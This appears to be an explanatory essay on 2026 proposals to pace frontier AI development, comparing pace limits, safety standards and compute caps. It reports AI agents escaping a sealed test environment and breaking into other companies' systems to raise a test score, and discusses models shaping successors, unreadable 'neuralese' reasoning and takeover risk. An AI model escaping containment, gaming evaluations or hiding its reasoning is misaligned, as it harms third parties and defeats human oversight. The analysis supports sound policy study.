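# Slowing frontier AI training: coordinated pacing, and how it differs from setting safety standards

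## Why people inside AI companies began asking for a slower pace

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the summer of 2026, employees of these companies, and then several of their heads, argued publicly that AI capability might soon advance faster than anyone could learn to control it. They wanted the means to slow that advance. Pacing means deliberately delaying the arrival of AI of a given capability, though development may continue. A pause is more drastic and halts some or all frontier development for a time. Many of the same people also favour audits by outsiders and safety standards, which are requirements that a model or a company must meet, however long that takes. Audits and standards concern how carefully a company builds a model, and only sometimes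 how soon.

### How companies build a frontier model

Researchers begin work on a new model by training many small ones to learn which changes to the design, the data or the training method improve the results. They then start the large training run, called pretraining, in which tens of thousands of specialised chips or more run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts text and other data well. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but few useful habits, so the company trains it further. People and other models grade its answers, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks such as programming and receives a reward for each success. Staff usually work with the finished model before any customer does, so a rule that applies only at release leaves the company free to use the model internally, including to build the next one.

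Training, testing and running AI models all require compute, the processing capacity that companies often count in chip-hours. Compute is expensive and scarce, so a company has to divide its supply among capability research (the experiments, data generation and training runs that make models more capable), safety work and serving paying customers.

AI models now do part of AI research. A researcher describes an experiment, and a coding agent, a model that can run programs and carry out tasks with many steps, writes the code, starts the run and monitors it for faults. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March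 2028. Its people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. If models took over those decisions too, each generation could build the next with little human involvement. Researchers call the use of AI to build better AI recursive self-improvement, and this prospect motivates most of the calls to slow down.

### From the pause letter of 2023 to September 2026

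In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not, and no leading company paused training.

Three years later, an accident changed the mood. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These included Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Modal Labs. The agents broke in to raise their score on a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers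 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that one of the models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

The damage was small, but people were alarmed that nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, that many of them had cooperated, and that the company running them was slow to notice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and it led OpenAI to pause its own model training. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later reported similar but milder incidents.

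On 28 July, one week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked only that the US government support international work on the technical means and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reasons were that capability might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

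The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the statement by the end of the first day, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Willison (2026) found that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August. The list was unusual for its senior signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; OpenAI's chief research officer; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

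In July 2026 the signatories wanted a slowdown to be possible, but they did not ask anyone to slow down or stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The personal comments under the statement vary more, though. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that the world must coordinate to slow, while John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would start designing coordination mechanisms without waiting for Washington.

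The heads of the companies went further on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) gives the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published an essay proposing that the industry slow the growth of capabilities. An hour later, Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Musk's company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, and he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. That evening, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, added that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

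### The case for slowing

Amodei explained his change of mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year could not act coherently in the world, and they could hardly deceive anyone or break into a computer. He compares using them to study the dangers of advanced AI to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, so researchers can provoke a failure, trace its cause and test a remedy. Amodei believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on this work.

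This answers the 2023 objection better than it supports any particular length of delay. It also depends on the assumption that time is what safety research lacks. A company that slows its training runs but moves the freed staff and chips to products would gain little safety from the delay.

The other half of the case concerns speed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the employees' claims in a long report and distinguished two ways automated research could add to danger. Automation could bring risks forward, leaving less time to prepare defences, and it could remove people who might have noticed a problem from the process. IFP's example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose release marked a large jump in hacking ability. Companies and governments can absorb one such jump, but if one came every week, nobody could patch software or test safeguards before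 the next. IFP also raised the risk, which it called speculative, that a company could build an internal lead large enough to give it outsized economic or political power.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were misaligned, meaning they pursued something other than what their developers intended, but they were not very capable by the standards of what may follow. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That figure is one well-placed person's guess, not a projection from a measured trend. The underlying argument doesn't require a precise figure, because when capability grows faster than the methods for keeping models in check, the same fault does more harm each time it recurs.

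### Is progress speeding up, and is AI the reason?

In August 2026 the evidence still left room for doubt about whether AI progress had sped up. IFP's review cited a trend in which the length of software tasks that models could complete doubled about every seven months. It found that Anthropic's own measurements showed faster growth in capability, while those of Epoch AI, an independent research institute, showed no recent speedup. Anthropic publicly acknowledged that month that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Later evidence points more clearly towards acceleration.

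The doubling figure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Skilled people and AI models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and METR rates each task by how long the people need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The seven-month figure was already out of date in August. Early in the year a blog post, *METR Time Horizons*, had put the recent rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling in about three and a half months, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities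 were still growing exponentially, though Kinniment and colleagues add that they are getting harder to measure.

The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than the estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person thirty minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Models therefore moved through that range easily, and a tenfold gain there represented less progress than a tenfold gain at longer horizons. Beyond thirty minutes, the relation between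 task length and difficulty is close to regular again, so this flaw matters less for models whose horizons are already longer than that.

AI progress can speed up without AI causing the speedup. An undated Epoch AI analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, found faster progress since 2023 on three of four measures, including Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It linked the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers developed that method. Showing recursive self-improvement would require evidence from inside a company.

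METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records of training compute, headcount and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double their earlier rate, which METR measured between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, METR put the speedup at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

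That is the best single piece of evidence on the question, but it has weaknesses. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. The 80% figure is a judgment that METR called substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

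The redactions matter more because Anthropic had described the same facts to the public as "not yet by a factor of 2," which was accurate but told readers very little. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, pointed out that in the private version of the August report, which METR had read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

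The finding surprised METR's own team, which had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

OpenAI has published more of its data, which show results that vary by task. The November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

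The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, took these data as grounds for scepticism. A projection from METR's chart gives the best model of early September a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, rather than the usual 50%. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal work is 133 times shorter, or about twelve minutes. Even when he compared the same models, the gap was 33-fold. Part of the gap may exist because researchers gave agents tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. But he is surely right that real work is messier than a benchmark. Agents that fail often can still speed up research if people can spot the failures easily, so his figures are compatible with a real acceleration at Anthropic, though much less so with the idea that AI is about to run the whole research process.

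Models lag furthest in judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models at Epoch AI on tasks from the institute's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Choosing which experiments to run takes the same sort of judgment, and a company has to automate that choice before it can remove people from the research process.

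### Delayed benefits, doubtful runaways and commercial motives

Slowing AI development can also delay cures. Amodei's father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a slowdown will lead to deaths that could have been prevented, and opponents of pacing can cite its best-known advocate's own forecast. IFP replies that a company could move staff and chips from the riskiest automated research into spreading existing models, or into scientific tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Progress under such a limit might still be faster than it is today. This would help deliver the benefits of existing models, but it wouldn't help patients whose cures depend on models that nobody has built yet, for whom the length of the delay matters most.

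Others doubt that AI progress will keep accelerating. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, broke the supposed feedback loop into three steps: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort yields more capable models. With compute fixed, the loop speeds up only if each cycle brings a larger gain than the last. Based on METR's findings, Davidson now thinks that the first step is much stronger, and full automation of AI research nearer, than he had thought. He changed his mind only a little about the second step. The added labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without running short of compute for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck, but a shortage could still slow progress later. He thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating until it reaches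 superintelligence, is far from inevitable.

People who want the option to slow down can accept all of this. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to be in place before anyone knows whether they will be needed, and IFP would tie any limit to a threshold, so no limit would apply if the acceleration never comes. The doubt is a stronger argument against slowing now, which Amodei proposed in September.

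Within two days of the employees' statement, people were questioning the motives behind it. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed the charges: virtue signalling, naivety about China, regulatory capture (established companies shaping rules to keep rivals out), and asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He said that if they did not, the call for a slowdown was "another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

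The companies argue that if one of them stops alone, a less careful competitor will take the lead. OpenAI's halt in July showed that one company can stop for a while, but it did not oblige any rival to wait. The evidence on whether money motivates the companies is mixed. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, while Anthropic went public that autumn in an offering that Newsroom America called a blockbuster. Neither fact settles whether AI research is accelerating, which METR could examine without trusting anyone's intentions. Motives matter more once someone has to write the rules, and the companies have left much about those rules undecided. IFP noted that the employees' request was general enough to cover many different policies. The day after the four leaders endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz was still waiting to see whether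 they agreed on what "slow" meant.

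## How a limit on pace differs from a safety standard

A pace limit restricts speed directly. It may cap the rate of improvement, cap an input such as chip-hours for capability research, or set a minimum delay before a company may use a new model. It applies whatever a company's safety record, even if its models are perfectly safe. A safety standard sets a condition, such as passing a test for dangerous behaviour or protecting the model against theft. It slows only the companies that have not met the condition, and only until they do.

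A slowdown also has to be measured against a baseline. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses the date on which companies would otherwise have developed AI of the same capability (*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, 2026). By that measure, progress under a pace limit could still be faster than it is now. Dean W. Ball, a policy writer who signed the employees' July statement, expects this. In a comment reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he described a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's".

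### An illustration: two companies, a test and a wait

In a hypothetical example, companies A and B finish training similar models on the same day, and each wants to use its model for AI research. A regulator could require each model to pass a safety test first, which would take A 10 days and B 120. It could instead make every new model wait 60 days, whatever its test results. It could also apply both rules, with the waiting period running during testing.

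| Rule | Company A may proceed | Company B may proceed | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | Day 10 | Day 120 | 110 days |
| 60-day wait alone | Day 60 | Day 60 | None |
| Test and wait together | Day 60 | Day 120 | 60 days |

When both rules apply, each company proceeds on the later of its two dates, so adding the wait to the test delays A by 50 days but does not delay B. If the wait began only after a model had passed the test, A would proceed on day 70 and B on day 180, so whoever drafts such a rule has to specify when the wait begins.

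Now suppose both companies get better at passing the test, and need only 5 and 30 days. The test protects the public as well as before, but B's delay has fallen by three quarters, while under the wait both companies still proceed on day 60. A standard delays companies only for as long as they need to meet it, so the delay shrinks as they improve, whereas a fixed wait delays everyone equally until somebody changes the rule. This difference matters more if AI models take over much of the safety testing, because the test would then cause the least delay just when AI was also speeding up capability research.

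The frontier advances as soon as one company does. Under the test alone, that happens on day 10, even though B is held up for four months. A safety standard can cause long delays for companies that are slow to meet it while barely slowing the frontier.

The test has the advantage, though, of rewarding careful work. A's work earns it a lead of 110 days, which gives B a strong reason to catch up. A fixed wait removes that reward and lets B go ahead on day 60 with a model that still fails the test. Neither company has to spend the 60 days on safety.

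A rule that is legally a limit on pace can do very little to slow development. Holding up one step for 60 days does not necessarily delay the next generation of models by 60 days, since staff can keep working with older models in the meantime. Anthropic announced in November that it would postpone a large training run by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

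### Four questions and three types

Lifland sorts proposals by asking four questions about each of them:

- Is the limit conditional? A cap of 10% on the compute for AI research, applied throughout, is unconditional. A conditional limit applies only if something else is true, such as a bad risk assessment or a model crossing a capability threshold, so it may bind one company and not another, or the same company one week and not the next. Lifland regards this as a spectrum, with room in the middle for regulators who adjust a limit as they go.
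- What safeguards must the company adopt? One example is a ban on "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people cannot read, rather than in text.
- What limits does it place on the inputs to AI research, such as compute?
- What must outsiders verify in order to enforce it?

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) distinguishes three types of pacing tools. Input limits reduce the resources put into AI development. Safety gates are standards that developers must meet before they develop further. Speed limits allow only a limited amount of progress at a time. Leicht thinks sustainable pacing would combine all three in sequence.

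The two schemes fit together fairly well, although Leicht's types leave the question of verification open.

| Leicht's type | Is it conditional? | Safeguards | Limits on inputs | What outsiders must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input limit | Usually not | Not needed | Always | How much compute a company has and how it uses it |
| Safety gate | Yes, on safety | Required | While safeguards are missing | The safeguards, and that forbidden work has stopped |
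| Speed limit | Yes, on measured capability | Not needed | Probably, as the way to hold progress down | How capable the models are, including unreleased ones |

Lifland's word "conditional" covers both safety gates, which depend on whether a model is safe, and pace limits that depend on how capable it is. A limit that starts at a capability threshold and then applies to every company, safe or not, is conditional in Lifland's sense but is still a pace limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes something close to this, recommending aggressive pacing from roughly the point at which companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI.

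People use these labels loosely. For example, Lifland treats a waiting period before internal use as a limit on inputs, because researchers can't use their newest model in their work until it ends. Amodei calls the same measure a "speed limit". It looks more like an input limit under Leicht's definitions, because nobody has to measure how much progress the company makes.

The August proposal also classified pacing policies by who orders them, who audits them and how much access the auditor gets. A pace limit and a safety standard can be the same in all three respects. The same evaluator, working inside the company, could check chip records for the pace limit and safety tests for the standard, which is probably one reason people confuse the two policies.

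### Wanting one without the other

Leicht warns against confusing pacing with safety legislation. Someone may believe that AI models should meet certain safety standards, and that somebody should stop rogue swarms of agents, without wanting frontier development to slow down. Someone else may oppose every substantive safety rule but still want a slowdown, because it would give society and its defenders time to react, and they would then need fewer rules.

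Leicht even suggests that pacing could suit accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly. They have most to fear from a crackdown close to nationalisation, in which the government decides who may build or use AI. Politicians are most likely to impose such a crackdown if AI progress frightens them badly, and a moderate limit on pace now might prevent it.

This argument works because some harms come from the rate of change and not from a defect in any one model. IFP feared one such case, a rapid series of jumps in hacking ability. Leicht adds that a bill may take longer to pass than a generation of models lasts. Some bills in Congress rely on regular reports from the companies, but a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. No test of a single model would detect these problems, and Company A could pass every such test and still add to the problems by releasing a new model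 every few weeks.

Leicht warns that a country can pace without substantive safety requirements, yet he counts safety gates, which consist of such requirements, as a type of pacing. He is probably grouping tools by their possible effect on speed, and means that a country could choose the other two without the gates. But the gates slow a company only if it struggles to meet their requirements.

A company can also improve safety without changing the pace. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a company divides its compute. In the model, giving more compute to safety doesn't change when capabilities arrive if the compute comes from the customers' share, but delays them if it comes from capability research. The delay gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability, but the world also spends longer exposed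 to the risks of each level.

In Gan's baseline case, shifting compute from customers to safety work early on cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. Taken at face value, these results strongly support shifting compute to safety work and leaving the pace alone. But Gan's regulator puts a deadline on every capability milestone, so the model offers little evidence about long slowdowns. Its percentages also depend on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which is hard to know in advance.

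A requirement to do safety research can also limit pace, depending on where companies get the compute for it. The AI Futures Project proposed in August that companies devote at least 25% of their compute to safety research that they publish. If that were the only rule, companies could take all of that compute from serving customers, with no effect on pace. But the proposal would also reserve another 70% for outside customers, which would leave 5% for capability research and severely limit pace.

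### Standards that stop development, and limits that need standards

A strict enough safety standard can halt development altogether. One kind requires a company to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and to stop development until the case convinces outside auditors. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover, also writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

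If he is right, a strict auditor would have to reject every such case, making the standard amount to a pause, while a lenient auditor would accept them and slow nobody. Westover mainly expects auditors to be lenient, because the arguments will be confusing and the pressure to continue strong, though he lists an overly long halt as a lesser danger. Because the same standard could produce either result, a lawmaker who passes it cannot know how much delay it will bring.

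Even when a safety standard sets a numerical limit on risk, the choice of number can determine the pace of development. The AI Futures Project gave the example of a limit that would allow each frontier company about a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. It acknowledged that this was enormously high; US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Yet the group also thinks companies might find even 1% extremely difficult to achieve. If so, a regulator who insisted on anything like the aviation figure would stop frontier AI development, while one who chose 5% might hardly slow it.

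Some safeguards keep slowing a company after it has complied. Larsen and Dean (2026) point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a policy can slow AI development only by reducing an input or by making companies use their inputs less efficiently. A ban on neuralese works the second way, if models that reason in readable text need more compute to reach the same ability. In the two-company illustration, B's delay ended on the day it passed, but a safeguard that reduced efficiency would slow both companies for as long as they obeyed it. So a standard can also slow companies that meet it. That delay is still a by-product, and it would disappear if somebody found an equally safe method that didn't reduce efficiency.

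Safety standards also rely on some of the tools used to enforce pace limits. If a law forbids large training runs at companies that lack certain safeguards, officials enforcing it must know that none of those companies' data centres is doing such a run. Lifland concludes that even policies built around safeguards need some way to restrict inputs and to check how companies use their compute. Otherwise a company could break the rules on chips that auditors can't see.

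Pace limits also need standards of measurement. To apply a compute cap, a company has to log every job on its chips, convert usage on different kinds of chip into a common unit, and sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable. Larsen and Dean propose counting any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety, but they concede that such work is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. In their example, a company reduces the share of its compute that it uses for capability research from 64% to 19%. Companies and their auditors would have to agree on what to count before anyone could verify such a reduction at a real company.

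*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that limits based on calendar time are simpler because the public can see when companies release frontier models, even if the technical details stay secret. But somebody must still set thresholds to decide which releases count, and such limits are harder to apply to models in internal use, whose dates the public cannot see. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a lag of X months in two ways. Researchers may use only models at least X months old, or only models no more capable than those the company had trained X months earlier. An auditor can check the first from a date, but the second requires a way to measure capability.

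These measurement standards specify how an auditor should count chip-hours or compare models, which the auditor can do without judging whether any model is safe, so they are not safety standards. An exemption for safety research is the hard case, because much research improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project doubted that a regulator could separate the two and proposed that companies publish the work they do under the safety minimum. A company that used the exemption for capability research would then pay for the compute and share the results with its competitors.

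### Pacing as "adequate time"

Others see no need to separate pacing from safety standards. In his September essay, Amodei used pacing to mean that companies should take adequate time to align their models and put safeguards in place, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have done so. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". On this view, the safety work determines how long a company waits. If Company A needs 10 days for that work and an evaluator agrees, A has paced itself properly, and waiting another 50 days would be a waste.

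There are good reasons to prefer a safety standard to a limit on pace. Delay has no safety value in itself, and a fixed limit treats careful and careless companies alike. The AI Futures Project, which wants a much greater slowdown than Amodei does, calls the pace of progress an "imperfect proxy" for risk. It accepts that a constant compute cap would provide most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when that time is least useful. A good standard could also prescribe a better remedy. If staff catch a model trying to shape its successor to its own ends, they need to withdraw it and fix the fault, but a general slowdown might leave it running.

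But the view depends heavily on what "adequate" means. A company can judge that it has taken enough time to make its own model safe when hospitals, legislatures and software maintainers have had far too little time to prepare for it. The company may also misjudge how much time it needs. Westover compares waiting for a model to become dangerous with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may stop too late. Westover also says that a test of whether a model is safe to use does not cover the risk that someone will steal the methods behind it. That objection applies only to narrow standards, since a regulator can include security in the test, and the risk assessments that Amodei now proposes cover security.

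Outside confirmation also slows nobody unless someone can act on the result. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervision works because serious government penalties back it. Without such backing, an evaluator could report on day 10 that B's model had failed the test, and B could still use the model on day 11.

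Amodei's proposals do not quite fit his definition. In the second step of his September plan, he asked democratic countries for common safety standards "as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", which implies that the standards would not themselves set those limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, lists five principles for legislation. Three are risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and the other two are speed limits on recursive self-improvement and pacing itself. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he no longer relies on safety work alone to set the pace.

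### What remains of the distinction

Safety standards and pace limits can't be told apart by how much they slow AI, since a standard can stop all development and a pace limit can be too weak to have a noticeable effect. Nor can they be told apart by the institutions they require, because both need auditors, honest records and someone with the power to punish violations.

Safety standards and pace limits do differ in what ends a restraint. Any proposal can be tested by asking what would happen to a company that had shown, to everyone's satisfaction, that its new model was safe. Under a standard, the company could go ahead at once, but under a pace limit it would still have to wait or stay below its compute cap.

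Amodei's November principles, which Lifland quotes at length, include both a safety standard and a limit on pace. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, so a safe model would go through. If a model had significantly greater capabilities, everyone would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and its developer could not shorten the wait by proving it safe. An agency could extend the wait substantially. If it did so only for models that worried it, the extension would work like a safety standard added to a fixed minimum wait. Lifland supports the risk assessments, audits, evaluators and power to block, but he doesn't think they remove the need to slow down, and he also wants a longer wait.

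Officials enforcing a pace limit need dates, chip records and perhaps a measure of capability, while those enforcing a safety standard need a defensible judgment of whether a model is safe. That judgment is much harder to get for the most capable models, and easier for a government to abuse. The AI Futures Project notes that a compute limit applies to every frontier company, whereas a hostile official could fail a disfavoured company's safety case and nobody could prove bias. However, a cap set as a percentage still lets the company with the most chips do the most research. Even so, the group thinks the US government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, but would need competent assessors, whom it has yet to find, to enforce a ceiling on risk.

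## Caps on the compute spent on making models more capable

A compute cap limits the share of a company's compute that may go to capability research and lets the company choose how to use the rest. Larsen and Dean published a detailed version in November 2026. Under their plan, companies would first report how they divide their compute, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The companies would then move chips away from capability research until its share fell below the cap. Reporting could start before anyone agreed on a cap, and Larsen and Dean expect lawmakers could write a workable rule faster if companies had already practised.

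### Logging the chips

Each company would keep a database with an entry for every job on its chips, showing who started it, which chips it used, when and for how many hours. For research jobs, the company would also record the code and datasets. For customer traffic, it would also record the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the exchange.

Agents complicate the record because they can start jobs themselves. When a coding agent launches an experiment, the log would link the agent's entry to the experiment's. Otherwise, a company could file the agent's own small use of compute as routine office work and lose track of the much larger experiments the agent had started. Some customers also have contracts under which the company keeps no copy of their conversations, so the log would record how much text the model handled for them but not what the work was.

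A new chip does more computation per hour than an old one, so the company has to convert everything to one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. The conversion rate affects how much of the compute is attributed to research. Suppose a company runs 1,000 hours of research on a new chip and 1,000 hours of customer traffic on H100s. Research takes 75% of the compute if the new chip counts as three H100s, but 67% if it counts as two. Larsen and Dean would have companies publish their conversion rates, so outsiders could at least see when a rate seemed chosen to suit the company.

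The company would also estimate its idle capacity: spare machines kept ready for breakdowns, chips under repair, and new racks not yet in use. In Larsen and Dean's example, idle chips count towards the total. A company could therefore raise its research allowance under a percentage cap by owning chips it leaves switched off.

### What counts as capability research

Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean define capability research broadly, to include experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models that supports this work. Safety work also counts if it improves capability. They think the exact line matters little, as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute it has placed outside the cap.

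A broad definition of capabilities work makes the cap harder to evade, but it also restricts safety research. For example, training a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer makes it both safer and more useful, so the whole project would count against the cap. It would then compete with the next big training run for a small compute allowance, and a company in a race would probably choose the training run.

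In August the AI Futures Project proposed to rely on publication instead, by requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on published safety research. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability, and rise towards 25% if the results looked good. But companies would hesitate to use their best production code in experiments they had to publish, and safety research on second-rate code may reveal less about the models that matter. The group would let auditors approve some redactions case by case. Alternatively, auditors could estimate how much a company would gain from the capability insights in its safety work and adjust the minimum to match.

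IFP's narrower proposal would restrict only the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks, and only once they cross a threshold. This would leave much ordinary research unrestricted, but someone would have to judge which research is dangerous, which is harder than judging whether it improves a model.

### An example company before and after a cap

Larsen and Dean suggest that companies might publish their compute split every two weeks. Their example company starts by spending 64% of its compute on capability research. They count another 2% as capability work because it goes to customer traffic that the company later trains on. That traffic helps improve the next model, as a research experiment would, even though customers paid for it.

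| Use of compute | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% | −45 |
| Customer traffic the company later trains on | 2% | 1% | −1 |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% | +32 |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% | +7 |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% | +7 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The first split totals 100% only if the 2% is counted in addition to the 19% for customers; otherwise it totals 98%. In the second split, Larsen and Dean give 20% for all capability work and 19% for capability research, which implies 1% for the traffic used in training. With that 1% included, the second split totals 100%, and capability work falls from 66% to 20%.

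The example's starting point is plausible for at least one company, Anthropic. According to figures Gan collected from the company's own documents, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and safety work accounted for about 6% of its research compute in one week of that year. In the example, customers get 21% in total, and safety-type research gets 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to research, also about 6%. OpenAI would need a smaller change to meet a 20% cap, because it put only about half of its 2025 compute spending into research and development.

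Of the 46 points that the cap frees, 32, or about 70%, go to serving customers. This makes the policy easier for companies to accept, since they can sell the compute they take away from research. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move compute from research to serving users, though Leicht adds that a company better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs has less to lose. Because most of the freed compute goes to customers, the cap mainly provides more time. Safety-type research grows by only seven points, and the cap itself doesn't guarantee that increase.

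### How a smaller share slows progress

With fewer chips, researchers can test fewer ideas at once and run fewer coding agents, and each large training run has to take longer or be smaller. But research may not slow as much as compute falls, because researchers can drop their least promising experiments first.

A toy calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the speed of progress varies with the share of compute for capability work, raised to some power *p*:

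relative speed = (new share ÷ old share)^*p*

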